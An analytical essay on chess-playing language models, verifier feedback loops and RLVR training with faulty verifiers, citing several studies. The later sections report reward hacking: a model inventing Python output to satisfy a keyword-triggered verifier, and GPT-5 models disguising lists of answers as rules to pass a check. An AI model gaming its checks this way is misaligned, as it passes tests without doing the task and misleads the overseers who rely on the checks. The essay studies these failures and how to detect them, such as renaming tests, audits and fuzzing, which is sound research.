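Ethan Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained models. The evidence supports the slightly weaker claim that a high puzzle score alone isn't evidence of understanding, since KinGPT scores well on puzzles but has no ability outside them. KinGPT's result doesn't show how C1-4B finds its moves. Beaver's poor result suggests that training on game positions doesn't carry over to puzzles, but Beaver also had only about 1/240 as many positions as Woodpecker.

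Tang objects more generally that training makes a right answer more probable but doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is right. KinGPT-Chimera's moves were legal 99.5% of the time. At that rate, about 18% of games in which it made 40 moves would contain an illegal one. A short program that checks the rules would catch every illegal move. The share of legal moves may also drop in unfamiliar positions. When Pleiss and colleagues placed pieces at random, models that did little or no reasoning played no better than a program choosing random legal moves.

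### Whether the verifier loop helped RedPajama

Tang also tried the generate-and-test loop from the LLM-Modulo work, and it raised RedPajama's best-move accuracy from 1.2% to 21.2%. The model had up to ten attempts at each position, and Stockfish determined which moves were accepted. If the model gave an illegal move, the software returned a list of all the legal ones. If the move was legal but wrong, the software reported this and listed the alternatives.

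Tang calls the gain strong evidence that feedback from a verifier guides the model. A simple calculation, which isn't in the study, suggests otherwise. If a position has 40 legal moves and one of them is right, ten random choices will include the right one with probability

1 − (39/40)¹⁰ ≈ 0.22

The list appears only after the first rejection, so a fairer estimate adds the 1.2% that RedPajama solved at once to the 20% expected from nine random choices. The total is about 21%, almost exactly RedPajama's score. The match is partly luck, because the number of legal moves varies (the two examples printed in the study have 50 and 33) and some positions have several good answers. Still, the result is no evidence that RedPajama chose better than at random, and OpenLLaMA scored below the random estimate.

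The rise in legal moves from 19.3% to 95.3% is no more impressive, since after one failure the model only had to copy a move from the list. The loop does provide assurance about the moves it accepts, because Stockfish has checked each one. But Stockfish found the best move in all 600 positions, taking 0.05 seconds for each, so a system that only needs the move can skip the model.

The loop is more useful when the model proposes good candidates. Training made right answers more common. ChessGPT-Base had one among ten plain attempts in 58.7% of positions, against 2.0% for RedPajama, and an engine could have picked it out. With the loop's feedback, ChessGPT-Base reached only 33.8%, so it did better with fresh attempts.

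A developer can also use RLVR to make a model better at calling the program. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) let a 7-billion-parameter model run Python throughout training and testing. The model received a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. It averaged 52.4% on five sets of mathematics problems, while two models of the same size trained with RLVR but without code averaged 37.6% and 39.3%. The training data and methods also differed, so code may not account for the whole gap.

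### What a faulty verifier teaches

Verifiers used in training sometimes reject right answers and sometimes accept wrong ones. Programs that compare a mathematical answer with a stored one err mostly by rejecting right answers, for example because the model wrote 0.5 and the key has 1/2. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, which found that 38.5% were correct. Language models acting as judges and tests for code more often err by accepting wrong answers.

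If the errors are random, training can survive a surprising number of them. Let c be the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong ones. The average difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer is then

J = c − f

In theory, the model learns more slowly as J shrinks, learns nothing when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% with correct verdicts. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with only 30% of verdicts reversed, so J alone doesn't determine the outcome.

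Errors that follow a pattern can do far more damage, because the model can learn the pattern. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a verifier with deliberate faults. In one run, the verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write Python code and then make up its output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct verifier. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and mostly kept reasoning properly, but accuracy stalled at 64.3%. Once nearly every answer receives the reward, the advantages are close to zero, so the model learns little more.

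The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of later harm, because the model can learn to use even a rare word more often once the verifier rewards it. Wrongly rejecting answers in a particular format did less harm. The model stopped using that format and eventually reached a similar score.

Those faults were artificial, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring faults using 250 programming tasks with about three tests each. Zhang trained one copy of a small model on these tests and another on a stricter set of about 105 per task. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points, and nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs that Zhang examined had real bugs. But after training, the two copies' scores on new tasks differed by only 0.2 points.

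The bugs were already present in the untrained model's programs and didn't become more common during training. One likely reason is that the bugs differed from task to task, so the model had no single trick to learn. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the main runs lasted 400 steps, so a stronger model, or one trained for longer, might still learn one.

Scores can even rise when the verdicts contain no information. According to Gupta and Joshi, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, though one possibility is that Qwen had already seen many of the problems. An improvement after RLVR is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the verifier, unless the test is new and random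 rewards don't produce the same gain.

### Passing the check without doing the task

A verifier can work as designed and still reward the wrong behavior. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that separates eastbound from westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checked only whether the rule labeled the given trains correctly. Some models just listed the answers, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound". GPT-5 sometimes hid such a list in what looked like a rule.

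To detect this shortcut, the researchers renamed the trains and checked each answer again. Renaming breaks answers that list trains by name instead of stating a real rule. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which hadn't trained with RLVR, never used the shortcut. GPT-5-mini used it 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 at high. The researchers then trained two copies of another model, changing only the verifier. The copy trained with the original check increasingly earned rewards for answers that failed after renaming. This hardly happened with the copy whose verifier renamed the trains.

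The training record may not reveal that the program is accepting wrong answers, since they earn the same reward as right ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the information available during training is in general not enough to detect these errors. They propose auditing some of the answers to see whether they are actually correct, and using the results to correct the training. In their experiments, this reduced accepted errors and increased right answers even when the audits covered only part of the output.

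Developers can also look for faults in the verifier before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, which means running it on many unusual inputs to see what it wrongly accepts. Zhang ran 16 answers per task from the untrained model against both the weak and the strict tests. The tasks where the weak tests accepted programs that the strict tests rejected were mostly those where training later rewarded wrong code.

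If the finished system also uses a verifier at run time, that verifier should differ from the one that supplied the reward. The model has had thousands of chances to learn what the training verifier accepts, so passing it again is weaker evidence that an answer is right.
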